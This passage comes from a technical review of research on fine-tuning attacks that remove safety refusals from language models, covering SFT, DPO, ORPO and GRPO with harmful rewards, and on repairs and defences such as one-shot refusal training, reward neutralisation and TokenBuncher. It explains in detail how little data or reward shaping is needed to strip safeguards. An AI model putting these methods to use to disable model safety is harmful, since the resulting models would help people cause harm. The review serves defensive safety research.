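Large providers already do this in some form. Microsoft screens the training data, then evaluates the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI runs the 13-category test described in the previous section, but its DPO guide does not disclose the pass thresholds. Yoon and colleagues could still query all four of their commercial models after training, so any checks OpenAI applied at the time did not block those models. A test after training protects only if its harmful requests are varied enough and its thresholds strict enough to catch a model that has gone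 from answering 7% of them to 70%. The most useful comparison is with the same model before training, on the same requests, because a fixed threshold can miss a large change in a model that started out very safe.

Some warning could come before the final test. In Yoon and colleagues' curves, refusals to unseen harmful requests became less probable as training went on, long before anyone would have had to judge a generated answer. A provider who runs the training can compute the probability of such refusals at intervals, with little extra computation, and stop the job if it drops sharply. The final test would still be needed, because a model may refuse in words other than the ones being tracked.

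Honest customers need the same test for their own sake. OpenAI's guide advises them to evaluate their fine-tuned models, but a team trying to reduce over-refusal will naturally measure over-refusal. In the Llama-3.1 case, the team would have seen that 21 of 22 mistaken refusals were gone. To find the damage to safety, it would also have had to send the model harmful requests unrelated to its product. Chen and colleagues' results suggest first trying to repair such damage by adding harmful requests with refusals to the training mixture, then measuring both refusal rates again.

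## What the choice of loss changes in damage and repair

Two studies from 2026 compared several losses while holding other things roughly equal, and their results for ORPO appear to conflict. ORPO did the most damage to safety in one study and was among the least damaging in the other.

### Six methods on the same harmful data

Zhang and colleagues trained four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same few hundred harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The supervised methods trained the models to produce the harmful answer, while DPO and ORPO trained them to prefer it to the refusal.

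They tested six methods, but only three losses. Four of the methods minimise the same SFT loss and differ in which weights they train. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. QLoRA does the same on a compressed copy of the model, AdaLoRA gives more of the added weights to the parts that need them most, and IA3 trains only a few scaling factors. DPO and ORPO used LoRA matrices of the same size, so the fairest comparison of losses is between SFT with LoRA, DPO and ORPO. As a check, Zhang and colleagues also ran SFT on all of each model's weights. These are the attack success rates on their 1,900 test questions, in per cent:

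| Model | Before | SFT with LoRA | SFT on all weights | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 74 | 74 | 41 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 78 | 79 | 60 | 77 |
| GLM-4 9B | 25 | 75 | 80 | 43 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9 | 51 | 23 | 80 |
| Average | 29 | 59 | 71 | 42 | 75 |

ORPO has the highest average, but its lead over LoRA comes entirely from Gemma 2. On the other three models, LoRA averaged 76% and ORPO 74%, effectively a tie given the noise in the judges' scores. On Gemma 2, ORPO reached 80%, while none of the four supervised adapter methods exceeded 11%. SFT on all the weights reached 51%, so Gemma 2's resistance was partly to small adapters rather than to supervised training itself. With a second, smaller set of harmful answers, ORPO was the only one of the six methods that seriously damaged Gemma 2, raising its rate from 2% to 54%.

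ORPO also left the models capable. Their average score on the four capability tests was 73.6, against 74.7 before training and 68.5 after LoRA.

Differences in training setup weaken the comparison. Zhang and colleagues kept the default settings of two software libraries, one for the supervised methods and one for DPO and ORPO, and gave the supervised methods a learning rate several times higher. DPO and ORPO shared a library and a learning rate, so the gap between them is better evidence of the loss's effect than the gap between either of them and SFT. The researchers also did not tune DPO to do as much damage as possible, although adding training examples, within the range they tried, did not make it much more effective.

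The loss affected how much damage was done to the models, but had little effect on the kind of damage. After a successful attack, the models became unsafe in nearly the same categories of harm, regardless of the model or method. Training on the other dataset changed that pattern.

### Why ORPO did more damage than DPO

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ORPO's SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the harmful answer token by token. ORPO also makes the refusal less likely. DPO only compares the two responses, so it can make a refusal unlikely without teaching the model what to write instead.

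The gradients support a version of this. DPO does push up the preferred answer's probability, but its gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, even when it grows only because the refusal has become less likely. In the previous section's worked example, the weight would have dropped from 0.5 to about 0.04. If the preferred response is a harmful answer that is very improbable under the model, training can nearly stop before that answer becomes likely.

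ORPO's gradient has a part that does not fade in this way. Writing $z$ for the difference between the two responses' log-odds,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda\,\sigma(-z)\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

When the model strongly prefers $y_w$, the factor $\sigma(-z)$ approaches zero and the comparison contributes almost nothing. The first term keeps its full weight and continues to raise the probability of the harmful answer.

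This explains why ORPO beat DPO, but it explains less well why ORPO beat SFT on Gemma 2. The preference term in ORPO is usually a small addition to the SFT loss, yet ORPO reached 80% and SFT with LoRA reached 9%. Perhaps overcoming a model's strong refusals takes both a push away from refusing and a harmful text to copy. Differences in software and learning rate could also have contributed, and the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated runs.

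As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 for a single violent question. This technique converts the model's internal state at each layer into a word, as if that layer were the last. In the original model, layers 27 to 42 gave words such as "apologize" and "sorry", and LoRA left that pattern in place. DPO replaced the apologies with hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". After ORPO, the layers from 30 onwards gave words for means of harm. They conclude that ORPO overwrites the refusal mechanism, whereas DPO only weakens it.

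One question is too little evidence for such a general claim. The last layers are also close to the model's output, so the lens will show harmful words there in any model that is about to write them, regardless of how training changed the model. To show that ORPO rebuilt a mechanism, someone would have to intervene on those layers and measure the effect.

Even an intervention can mislead about where a behaviour resides. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removed refusals from six models by harmful fine-tuning, then copied each original model's internal state back in, one layer at a time. Refusals returned abruptly at a particular depth, which seemed to show where the damage was. But when they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack with a hundred harmful examples, refusals still fell to nearly zero in all six models. In Llama 3.1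 8B, the depth at which refusals could be restored moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. The logit-lens picture of Gemma 2 is best read as an illustration of one run, and it gives no reason to think that guarding layers 30 to 42 would stop ORPO.

### Repairing a damaged model

To test repairs, Zhang and colleagues retrained each damaged version of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with all six methods, using two public preference datasets: 950 examples from safe-rlhf, covering 19 categories of harm, and 500 from hh-rlhf, covering ten. DPO, the weaker of the two preference losses as an attack, was the best repair. With safe-rlhf, it reduced attack success the most, except in models damaged by LoRA or QLoRA. But DPO also lowered Llama 3.1's capability score more than the other methods did, though it hardly affected Gemma 2's. Nearly every method worked much less well with hh-rlhf.

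They attribute this to the data. In the attack, every pair contrasted a specific harmful answer with a stock refusal, so imitation had a clear target. In the repair datasets, the preferred response is only guaranteed to be more benign than the rejected one, and it may not be a refusal or even especially safe. A method that imitates such responses picks up their wording, while DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

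If that is right, imitation could make a safe model worse, and in some cases it did. Most of the attacks had barely damaged Gemma 2. When Zhang and colleagues "repaired" those versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO, which all imitate the preferred response, attack success went up. Repair also sometimes raised attack success in versions of Llama 3.1 that IA3 or DPO had damaged only slightly. Zhang and colleagues don't explain that increase. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little to learn from answers that are only better than a bad alternative.

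Imitation can also teach a model to refuse too much. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model trained for safety in Hausa by SFT on the study's best data wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. Because DPO was applied after SFT, the result does not show what DPO would do alone. The high refusal rate after SFT shows why a repair needs a test of over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues do not report one, so some of the safety that DPO restored in their experiments could have come from refusing too much.

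Supervised repair can work far better than it did for Zhang and colleagues. A different group, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, retrained damaged models on a single harmful request paired with a refusal, which they had selected from 256 candidates:

| Model | Attack success before damage | After damage | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
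| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

In models that had also learned an ordinary task, performance on that task barely changed. Using more refusals added little safety and began to hurt performance. The result also depended on which refusal was used. On Llama 2 7B, an example refusing a general request reduced attack success to zero, whereas one refusing a request about malware left it at 16.4%.

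The results probably differ because this repair trained the model to imitate a plain refusal instead of whichever response an annotator had found less bad. *Safety at One Shot* also found that the gradient from one refusal overlaps heavily with the average gradient from many. That fits the evidence in the previous section that refusals share internal features, and it suggests why so little data can weaken or restore them. But *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found that retraining on refusals only partly reduced harmful responses, so one example may not always be enough. The one-shot tests also did not measure over-refusal.

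Some repairs use no training loss. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the damaged model's weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and uses a small network beside the model to send harmful prompts to a refusal. It reduced harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, but it protects the model only while whoever serves the model keeps it switched on. Lee, Lee and colleagues restored refusals in four models by removing the two largest components of the weight change from fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary changes to the training run weakened this repair, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it.

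### Damaging and repairing the same model repeatedly

Open models can pass through many hands, so Zhang and colleagues damaged and repaired Llama 3.1's safety five times in a row, using ORPO for both. When they used safe-rlhf data for the repairs, both the attacks and the repairs became less effective with each round, and capability declined modestly. With hh-rlhf data, the first repair lowered attack success only from 74% to 63%, and in later rounds attack success settled at about 77% after both attacks and repairs.

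The best repair data were the attack's own pairs with the labels swapped, but even these did not undo the damage exactly, and the same drift appeared over the rounds. ORPO's formula gives a reason to expect this, since only the lighter $\lambda$ term lowers the probability of the response preferred in the previous round. The experiment covers one model and one loss, so it does not show whether alternating rounds of DPO would drift similarly.

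### The same losses on harmless data

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked how much safety a model loses while it learns something harmless. They mostly trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity, and repeated some of the experiments on four Gemma and Qwen models. All runs used LoRA with the same settings and learning rate. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000.

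The comparison covered six objectives, namely SFT, DPO, ORPO, one that added a light KL penalty for drifting from the reference model, conditional fine-tuning, and inoculation prompting. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt so that the model can tie its behaviour to the marker. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model associates that behaviour with the request.

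A classifier measured safety by scoring answers to harmful requests written in five well-known jailbreak formats. Up to 50,000 tokens, the objectives were about equally vulnerable. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, attack success rose fastest for SFT and DPO and more slowly for ORPO and KL-regularised training. ORPO ended lowest on the mathematics task, at 8.7% after 800,000 tokens.

The averages over all jailbreaks and training budgets show much smaller differences. These are attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals of between 1.0 and 1.9 points either side:

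| Objective | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

Averaging in the short runs hides some of the later separation. Even so, the table does not support Vennemeyer and colleagues' claim that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable across domains. Outside mathematics, every gap is within the margin of error. In mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest rate and KL-regularised training has the highest, and their intervals do not overlap. ORPO's clearest advantage is also in mathematics, while this measure offers little support for the KL penalty.

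The KL penalty did better when Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the models for narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits. After 400,000 to 800,000 training tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting endorsed these traits more often, while ORPO and KL-regularised models showed no significant change. The test covers a narrow set of traits and does not measure whether a model will help with a harmful request.

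ORPO's safety also came with lower accuracy on the new task. After 800,000 tokens, it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while inoculation prompting solved 73.5% with an attack success rate of 9.3%, only 0.6 points above ORPO's. The ORPO model may have stayed safer simply because it learned less from the same number of tokens and so moved less from its safe starting point. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy would better separate this explanation from an effect of the loss itself.

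The training data also differed slightly. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the dispreferred ones for DPO and ORPO, so both methods trained against unsafe text, while plain SFT did not. This could explain ORPO's advantage over SFT, but not its advantage over DPO. They hypothesise that the SFT term keeps ORPO close to the task while the comparison pushes it away from unsafe text. The paper's formulas also differ from the standard ones, as its DPO formula omits the reference model and its ORPO formula compares log-probabilities instead of odds. If the code follows these formulas, the study tested close variants of DPO and ORPO instead of the standard losses.

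### A loss has no safety ranking of its own

ORPO's two results are compatible because they came from different kinds of preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues made a harmful answer the preferred response and a refusal the dispreferred one, so ORPO trained the model to imitate the harmful answer and made the refusal less likely. In *Objective Matters*, the preferred response was a harmless solution and the dispreferred ones included unsafe text, so ORPO trained the model to imitate the solution and made the unsafe text less likely. Learning from both responses at once made ORPO an effective attack, and may also have made it a fairly safe way to teach mathematics.

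Experiments with SFT alone support the same conclusion. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of harmless data with the same target answers. The original model refused 94% and 91% of the prompts in two of these sets, but training on one led to an attack success rate of 5%, and training on the other to 69%. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is larger than any difference between losses in *Objective Matters*. Harmless SFT can even make a model safer. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), SFT on ordinary instructions restored many of the refusals that weight editing had removed from several models.

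DPO's results need a similar explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DPO with harmful answers preferred raised attack success on Llama 3.1 8B by only 6 points. In the customer case from the previous section, Yoon and colleagues used DPO with harmless answers, and attack success on the same model rose by 76 points. Their tests and judges differed, but hardly by enough to explain a 70-point gap. Zhang and colleagues used far more pairs and more passes over them, so too little training doesn't explain their smaller rise. Adapters don't explain it either, because in another of Yoon and colleagues' experiments on this model, DPO did more damage with LoRA than with full training.

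The most likely cause is the preferred response. In Yoon and colleagues' main experiments, the model already assigned high probability to the preferred answers, so once it stopped refusing, it could answer harmful requests in its usual way. Zhang and colleagues took their harmful answers from another model, so Llama 3.1 would have assigned them low probability. DPO could then reduce its loss by making the refusal less likely, without making those answers likely.

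Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO failed because it gave the model no direct supervision towards a harmful answer. That doesn't explain why Yoon and colleagues' models gave harmful answers without training on any. Neither group ran both kinds of pair under the same settings, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

### Choosing a loss

A provider gains little safety by withholding ORPO from customers, because ordinary SFT with harmful answers did about as much damage on three of Zhang and colleagues' four models. SFT is also the method that a fine-tuning service is most likely to offer. DPO isn't a safe choice either, given the damage it did with harmless pairs, even though it performed badly in their attack.

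For a team adapting a model to a harmless task, the dispreferred responses deserve more attention than the choice of loss. Training pushes the model away from harm if those responses are unsafe, but towards compliance if they are refusals. In short runs, *Objective Matters* gives no reason to choose a loss for its safety, so the team can pick the one that learns the task best. In longer runs, it should compare losses at the same task accuracy, using harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Inoculation prompting is worth including in that comparison because it needs no preference pairs and reduced accuracy only slightly, though it did not prevent the change in personality.

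Someone with a damaged model should go back to the original weights if they are available, since the repeated rounds suggest that repair leaves traces. Otherwise, they should first measure the damage, because repairing a model that is still safe can make it worse. A few plain refusals take almost no effort to try. If they are not enough, DPO on pairs that cover many kinds of harm has the best record among the losses that Zhang and colleagues tested. The repaired model should then be tested for capability and over-refusal as well as on harmful requests.

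## Reinforcement learning with a harmful reward, and defences against it

Most of the attacks described so far required someone to supply the responses that the model learned from. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so the attacker supplies only the requests and a scorer. If the scorer rewards complying with harmful requests, the same method that developers use to teach refusals removes them.

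### Reversing the reward reverses the update

GRPO compares each response's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model writes four responses to a harmful request, one of which is a refusal, and a safety scorer gives the refusal 1 and the three compliant answers 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx 1.73 \quad \text{for the refusal}, \qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58 \quad \text{for each compliant answer}.$$

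Now replace every reward $r$ with $1-r$. The mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage changes sign:

| Response | Safety reward | Advantage | Reversed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 1 | 1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Each compliant answer | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |

This holds for any group, because $(1-r_i) - \text{mean}(1-r) = -(r_i - \text{mean}(r))$. At the first update, when the model still equals its reference, reversing the reward exactly negates the change to the weights. After that the two runs diverge, since each model learns from the responses it now writes.

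Equal scores still teach the model nothing, whether all four responses refused or all four complied.

The size of the rewards hardly matters, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. A refusal that scores slightly higher because it is less firm than the rest can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a fully harmful answer. To block this kind of training, a defender has to make the scores equal, not just low.

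### Why the attacker needs no harmful answers

A safety-trained model seldom complies with a harmful request, but its probability of complying is rarely zero. If it complies 5% of the time, a group of four responses contains at least one compliant answer with probability $1-0.95^4 \approx 19\%$. When that answer is the only one in its group, a harmful reward gives it an advantage of 1.73, and compliance becomes more likely in the next group. If the model complies only once in a thousand responses, 0.4% of groups contain a compliant answer, so the attack has much less signal to train on at the start.

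Scorers usually give graded marks, so training can begin while the model still refuses every harmful request. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) shows one model's successive answers to a harmful request during such an attack. The model first refused outright. Its next answer, which the scorer rated slightly higher, added harmless alternatives to the refusal, and soon afterwards the model complied in full.

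*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three losses on Llama 3 8B using the same small set of harmful requests. GRPO used only the requests and reached an attack success rate of 97%. SFT and DPO also used harmful answers from another model, and reached 84% and 42%. The DPO model tended to repeat the request instead of answering it. This fits the previous section's explanation of why DPO did little damage with another model's answers. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, which the model already gives some probability.

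GRPO also moved the model less than SFT did, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.03 on harmful requests, against 0.18 after SFT. This weakens the case for the drift penalty as a safeguard. Attack success fell only from 97% to 94% when Liu and colleagues kept the penalty in the loss, and to 87% when they subtracted it from the reward instead. A heavier penalty would presumably have lowered it further.

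*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data when a fixed rule sets the reward, because no outside labels enter the training. This is a good reason for a developer who worries about data contributors to consider GRPO, but it does not protect against a customer who writes the reward. The robustness claim also assumes that the developer's own machines generate the responses. The paper cites an attack by Blagoev and colleagues on a decentralised system where untrusted machines generated them.

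### Training on one mild request

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, tested how little data such an attack needs. They ran GRPO on 15 open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using one fairly mild harmful request and no example answers, and another model scored the responses. The models then refused less often across many kinds of harm unrelated to that request.

The most detailed results are for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On Sorry-Bench, which sorts requests into 44 categories, attack success rose from 13% to 93% overall and ended at 60% or higher in every category. On three other benchmarks it rose from about zero to more than 90%. On a fifth, StrongREJECT, it reached only 46%, so the loss of refusals was broad but not complete.

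The model stayed capable, with accuracy rising from 79% to 82% on school mathematics and from 49% to 55% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, although instruction following dropped from 69% to 59%. Russinovich and colleagues also scored each method by multiplying attack success by the share of capability that remained. Across all 15 models, training on one request averaged 79%, training on a full set of harmful requests averaged 81%, and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove a refusal direction, averaged 69%. The team adjusted the training for each model family to avoid losing capability, so the results show what a careful attacker could achieve after tuning rather than on a first attempt.

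Russinovich and colleagues suggest that training on one request affects many others because it changes a general notion of harmfulness inside the model. They asked Gemma 3 12B to rate 100 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful), before and after training. The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 requests received a lower rating. However, the later ratings are themselves outputs of the retrained model. The model also still rated most of the requests as fairly harmful, so failing to recognise harm cannot be the whole reason for its compliance.

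In their second experiment, they examined Gemma 2 9B's internal activity. Removing the original model's main refusal directions cut refusals from 100% to 29% on a set of 42 harmful requests. Removing the directions they found in the attacked model cut them only to 62%. The attack had rotated the refusal directions without erasing them, which matters for any repair or monitor that relies on the original ones.

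An experiment on images gives indirect support to the idea that refusals in language models share a mechanism. Russinovich and colleagues used the same method to train a safety-tuned image generator on sexual content. Harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They offer a plausible but untested explanation that a language model already has the knowledge and needs only to stop refusing, whereas an image generator may never have learned some harmful concepts.

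The amount of harmful text in a training job is a poor guide to its risk, as was also the case with harmless DPO data. Microsoft, where the team works, advises developers to test safety as well as capability whenever they adapt a model.

### Is reinforcement learning worse than SFT?

Rosati and colleagues gave an early warning about reverse preference attacks in *Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks Is Difficult* (2024). These attacks train a model on feedback that favours harmful responses. Liu and colleagues credit the paper with showing that such training can be even more destructive than harmful SFT. According to Feng and colleagues, the attacks also readily bypassed existing defences against harmful fine-tuning.

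Feng and colleagues then compared the two methods with roughly equal computing time. They ran SFT at three learning rates, since a higher rate changes the model faster. The harmful score in this table is an attack success rate, and WMDP-evil is their test of hazardous knowledge in openly malicious questions. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Harmful score, HarmBench | Harmful score, StrongREJECT | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | WMDP-evil |
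|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 5.75 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 15.0 |
| SFT, low rate | 22.75 | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 30.4 |
| SFT, common rate | 38.25 | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| SFT, high rate | 44.0 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 |

Reinforcement learning damaged safety at least as much as any of the SFT runs and left the model's mathematical ability intact. The SFT runs either did less damage to safety or greatly reduced the model's capabilities. A second, stronger judge gave the attacked model's HarmBench responses an average of 9.0 out of 10 for harmfulness, up from 4.2 before the attack, so the model's harmful score of 45% does not mean that it refused the other 55% of requests.

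The fall in GSM8K accuracy to 33% probably overstates how much mathematical ability the SFT model lost. Accuracy on MATH, which contains harder problems, fell by only 9 points. A model that had lost its ability to reason should have done worse on the harder test. SFT trains the model to copy the style of the training answers, so the model may have stopped writing out its working on easy questions, or changed how it presents the result.

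Liu and colleagues also found reinforcement learning more effective than SFT on the same model. They used far fewer harmful examples, and SFT barely changed average accuracy on three tests, including GSM8K (87.7%, against 87.9% before). Attacks still succeeded 75% of the time on one benchmark and 85% on another. With their version of reinforcement learning, attack success reached 92% and 97%, and accuracy was 88.4%. So SFT does not always force an attacker to choose between harm and capability, contrary to what Feng and colleagues argue. Both studies support the conclusion that reinforcement learning removes refusals more completely, with little loss of skill and no need to collect harmful answers.

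Most of the rise in the WMDP-evil score, from 15% to 65%, could come from the model's greater willingness to answer rather than from new knowledge. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the original model scored lower because it refused many of the questions.

The attack depends on the scorer, the model that rates responses during training. Feng and colleagues saw models learn, in extreme cases, to write responses that the reward model rated highly but people did not find dangerous, so they used different models for scoring and evaluation. But the scorer does not have to be exceptional. Replacing Liu and colleagues' scorer with another open model lowered attack success only from 97% to 94%.

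Reasoning before answering also gave some protection. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 8B, the attack reached 70% when the model wrote out its reasoning first and 92% when it did not. Changing the reward removed much of that protection, so a provider should not rely on it.

### Putting the safety reward back

After removing Llama 3 8B's refusals with a reversed reward, Liu and colleagues tried to restore them by switching the reward back and training on the same requests. Attack success barely changed, from 96.9% to 96.5%, while average accuracy fell from 81% to 53%. But the same safety reward lowered attack success from 29% to 0.4% on a DeepSeek reasoning model that had received no dedicated safety training.

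They conclude that safety training imposes only surface constraints, which this kind of reward cannot restore once an attack has broken them. The way GRPO calculates its updates suggests a simpler explanation. The DeepSeek model already gave many safe responses, so its groups contained many answers that the safety reward could favour. The attacked Llama 3 almost never refused, so most of its groups would have contained only harmful answers. Their scores would have differed only through small variations between those answers, and dividing by the standard deviation would have scaled these differences up into full-sized updates that had little to do with safety. That could also explain the lost accuracy.

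Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, someone repairing such a model should first train it on refusals with SFT, as the one-example repair in the previous section did, and only then consider reinforcement learning.

The same arithmetic suggests a defence. If the attacker's scorer gives all of a model's responses the same score, the model should be hard to train in either direction. Two hardening methods try to produce such a model.

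### Making every response score the same

Cao's method, reward neutralisation, trains a model to respond to harmful requests with very short refusals that contain almost no information. It uses GRPO with a reward that is highest for a terse refusal and lower for one that explains, elaborates or offers alternatives. If every response in an attacker's group is then an equally empty refusal, the scores are equal and the advantages are zero.

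Cao attacked three models with and without this hardening and scored their responses from 0 to 10 for harmfulness:

| Model | Before the attack | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hardened | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
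| Ministral 8B, hardened | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The hardened models resisted the attack far better, but only Ministral's score stayed flat. Qwen's rose from 0.1 to 2.0 between steps 50 and 200, so the attack was still making some progress when it ended.

Cao's theory requires the expected reward to stay low and roughly constant for any reward function an attacker might choose. This can't be guaranteed if the sampled responses differ at all, because some reward function will score them differently, and GRPO amplifies small differences. The defence can therefore work only to the extent that the responses are alike.

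The experiment was also narrow, covering only two domains, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, with a separate round of hardening and 20 new requests for each. Cao did not measure capability or over-refusal, or test an attacker who knew about the defence. Cao prints one answer from a hardened model late in the attack, and it is a short string of nonsense. The undefended model's answer to the same request is also incoherent. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect incoherent text, and the attack may have been cruder than those Liu and Russinovich used. Reward neutralisation is promising, but there is too little evidence for it to support a release decision.

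### Lowering entropy on harmful requests

TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues' defence, works on the variation between responses instead of their content. Entropy measures that variation. For a choice among options with probabilities $p(v)$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is zero when one option is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Feng and colleagues prove that low entropy limits how fast a reward can change the model:

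$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)}, \qquad C = L\,(R_{\max} + \beta\kappa).$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's objective, the expected reward minus the drift penalty, and $\bar{H}$ is the model's average entropy on the attacker's requests. The constant $C$ combines three assumed bounds: $R_{\max}$ on the size of any reward, $\kappa$ on how far any response's log-probability has moved from the reference model, and $L$ on how strongly the logits respond to a change in the parameters.

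The proof treats each response as a single option with probability $\pi(y)$. For a sampled response $y$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_y - \pi$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The average squared length of this vector is $1-\sum_y \pi(y)^2$, which is zero if one response is certain. Jensen's inequality gives $\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \ge e^{-H}$, so this average is at most $1-e^{-H} \le H$. Taking the square root and multiplying by the largest possible reward and by $L$ gives the bound.

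Because of the square root, the ceiling falls slowly as compliance becomes rarer. Suppose a model can give only two responses, a refusal and a compliant answer. If they are equally likely, $\sqrt{H}$ is 0.83. If the compliant answer has a probability of one in a thousand, $\sqrt{H}$ is 0.09. Compliance is then 500 times rarer, but the ceiling is only about nine times lower. The true gradient may be well below the ceiling, so the bound shows why the idea could work but not how much protection a given model has.

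Other gaps separate the theorem from the defence in practice:

- It covers raw rewards, whereas GRPO rescales them. The same proof works if $\sqrt{G-1}$, the largest advantage possible in a group of $G$ responses, replaces the reward limit.
- It concerns the entropy of whole responses, whereas TokenBuncher lowers the average entropy per token. A long response can have a low average and still leave room for many variants.
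- The limit $\kappa$ holds only early in training. Nothing in the theorem stops entropy from rising again later.

Feng and colleagues first applied the idea directly, by minimising the average token entropy on a set of harmful requests, but this generalised poorly. After a reinforcement-learning attack on Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful score on HarmBench was 40.5% with this defence and 45.0% without it. During the first ten steps of an attack on the 3B model, most responses earned low rewards, but a noticeable share still earned high ones. The low entropy had not carried over to all of the attacker's requests, and a few exceptions are enough for GRPO to work.

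TokenBuncher therefore makes low entropy a reward and trains with GRPO. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled response $y$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\bar{H}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful},\\ -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless},\end{cases}$$

where $\bar{H}(y \mid x)$ is now the average entropy per token along the response. On harmful requests, training favours the responses that the model wrote with the most certainty. On harmless ones, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Feng and colleagues argue that sampling exposes training to rare responses that the direct method handles badly.

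Neither line of the reward depends on whether the model refuses. A model that complied with complete certainty would score as well as one that refused with complete certainty, so the method depends on the model being fairly safe already. For example, a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from a larger one answered 25% of HarmBench's requests harmfully before hardening, 12.5% after hardening and 11.5% after an attack. TokenBuncher stopped the attack from making the model more harmful, but the rate of harmful answers was still about half what it had been before hardening.

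### Tying compliance to lost capability

Low entropy alone does not stop an attack from restoring compliance, because pushing one refusal token close to certainty shrinks the probabilities of all the other tokens but keeps their order. Suppose the refusal token has a probability of 0.99, a token that begins a compliant answer has 0.009, and the remaining tokens share 0.001. If an attack suppresses the refusal token, the compliant token has about 90% of the remaining probability.

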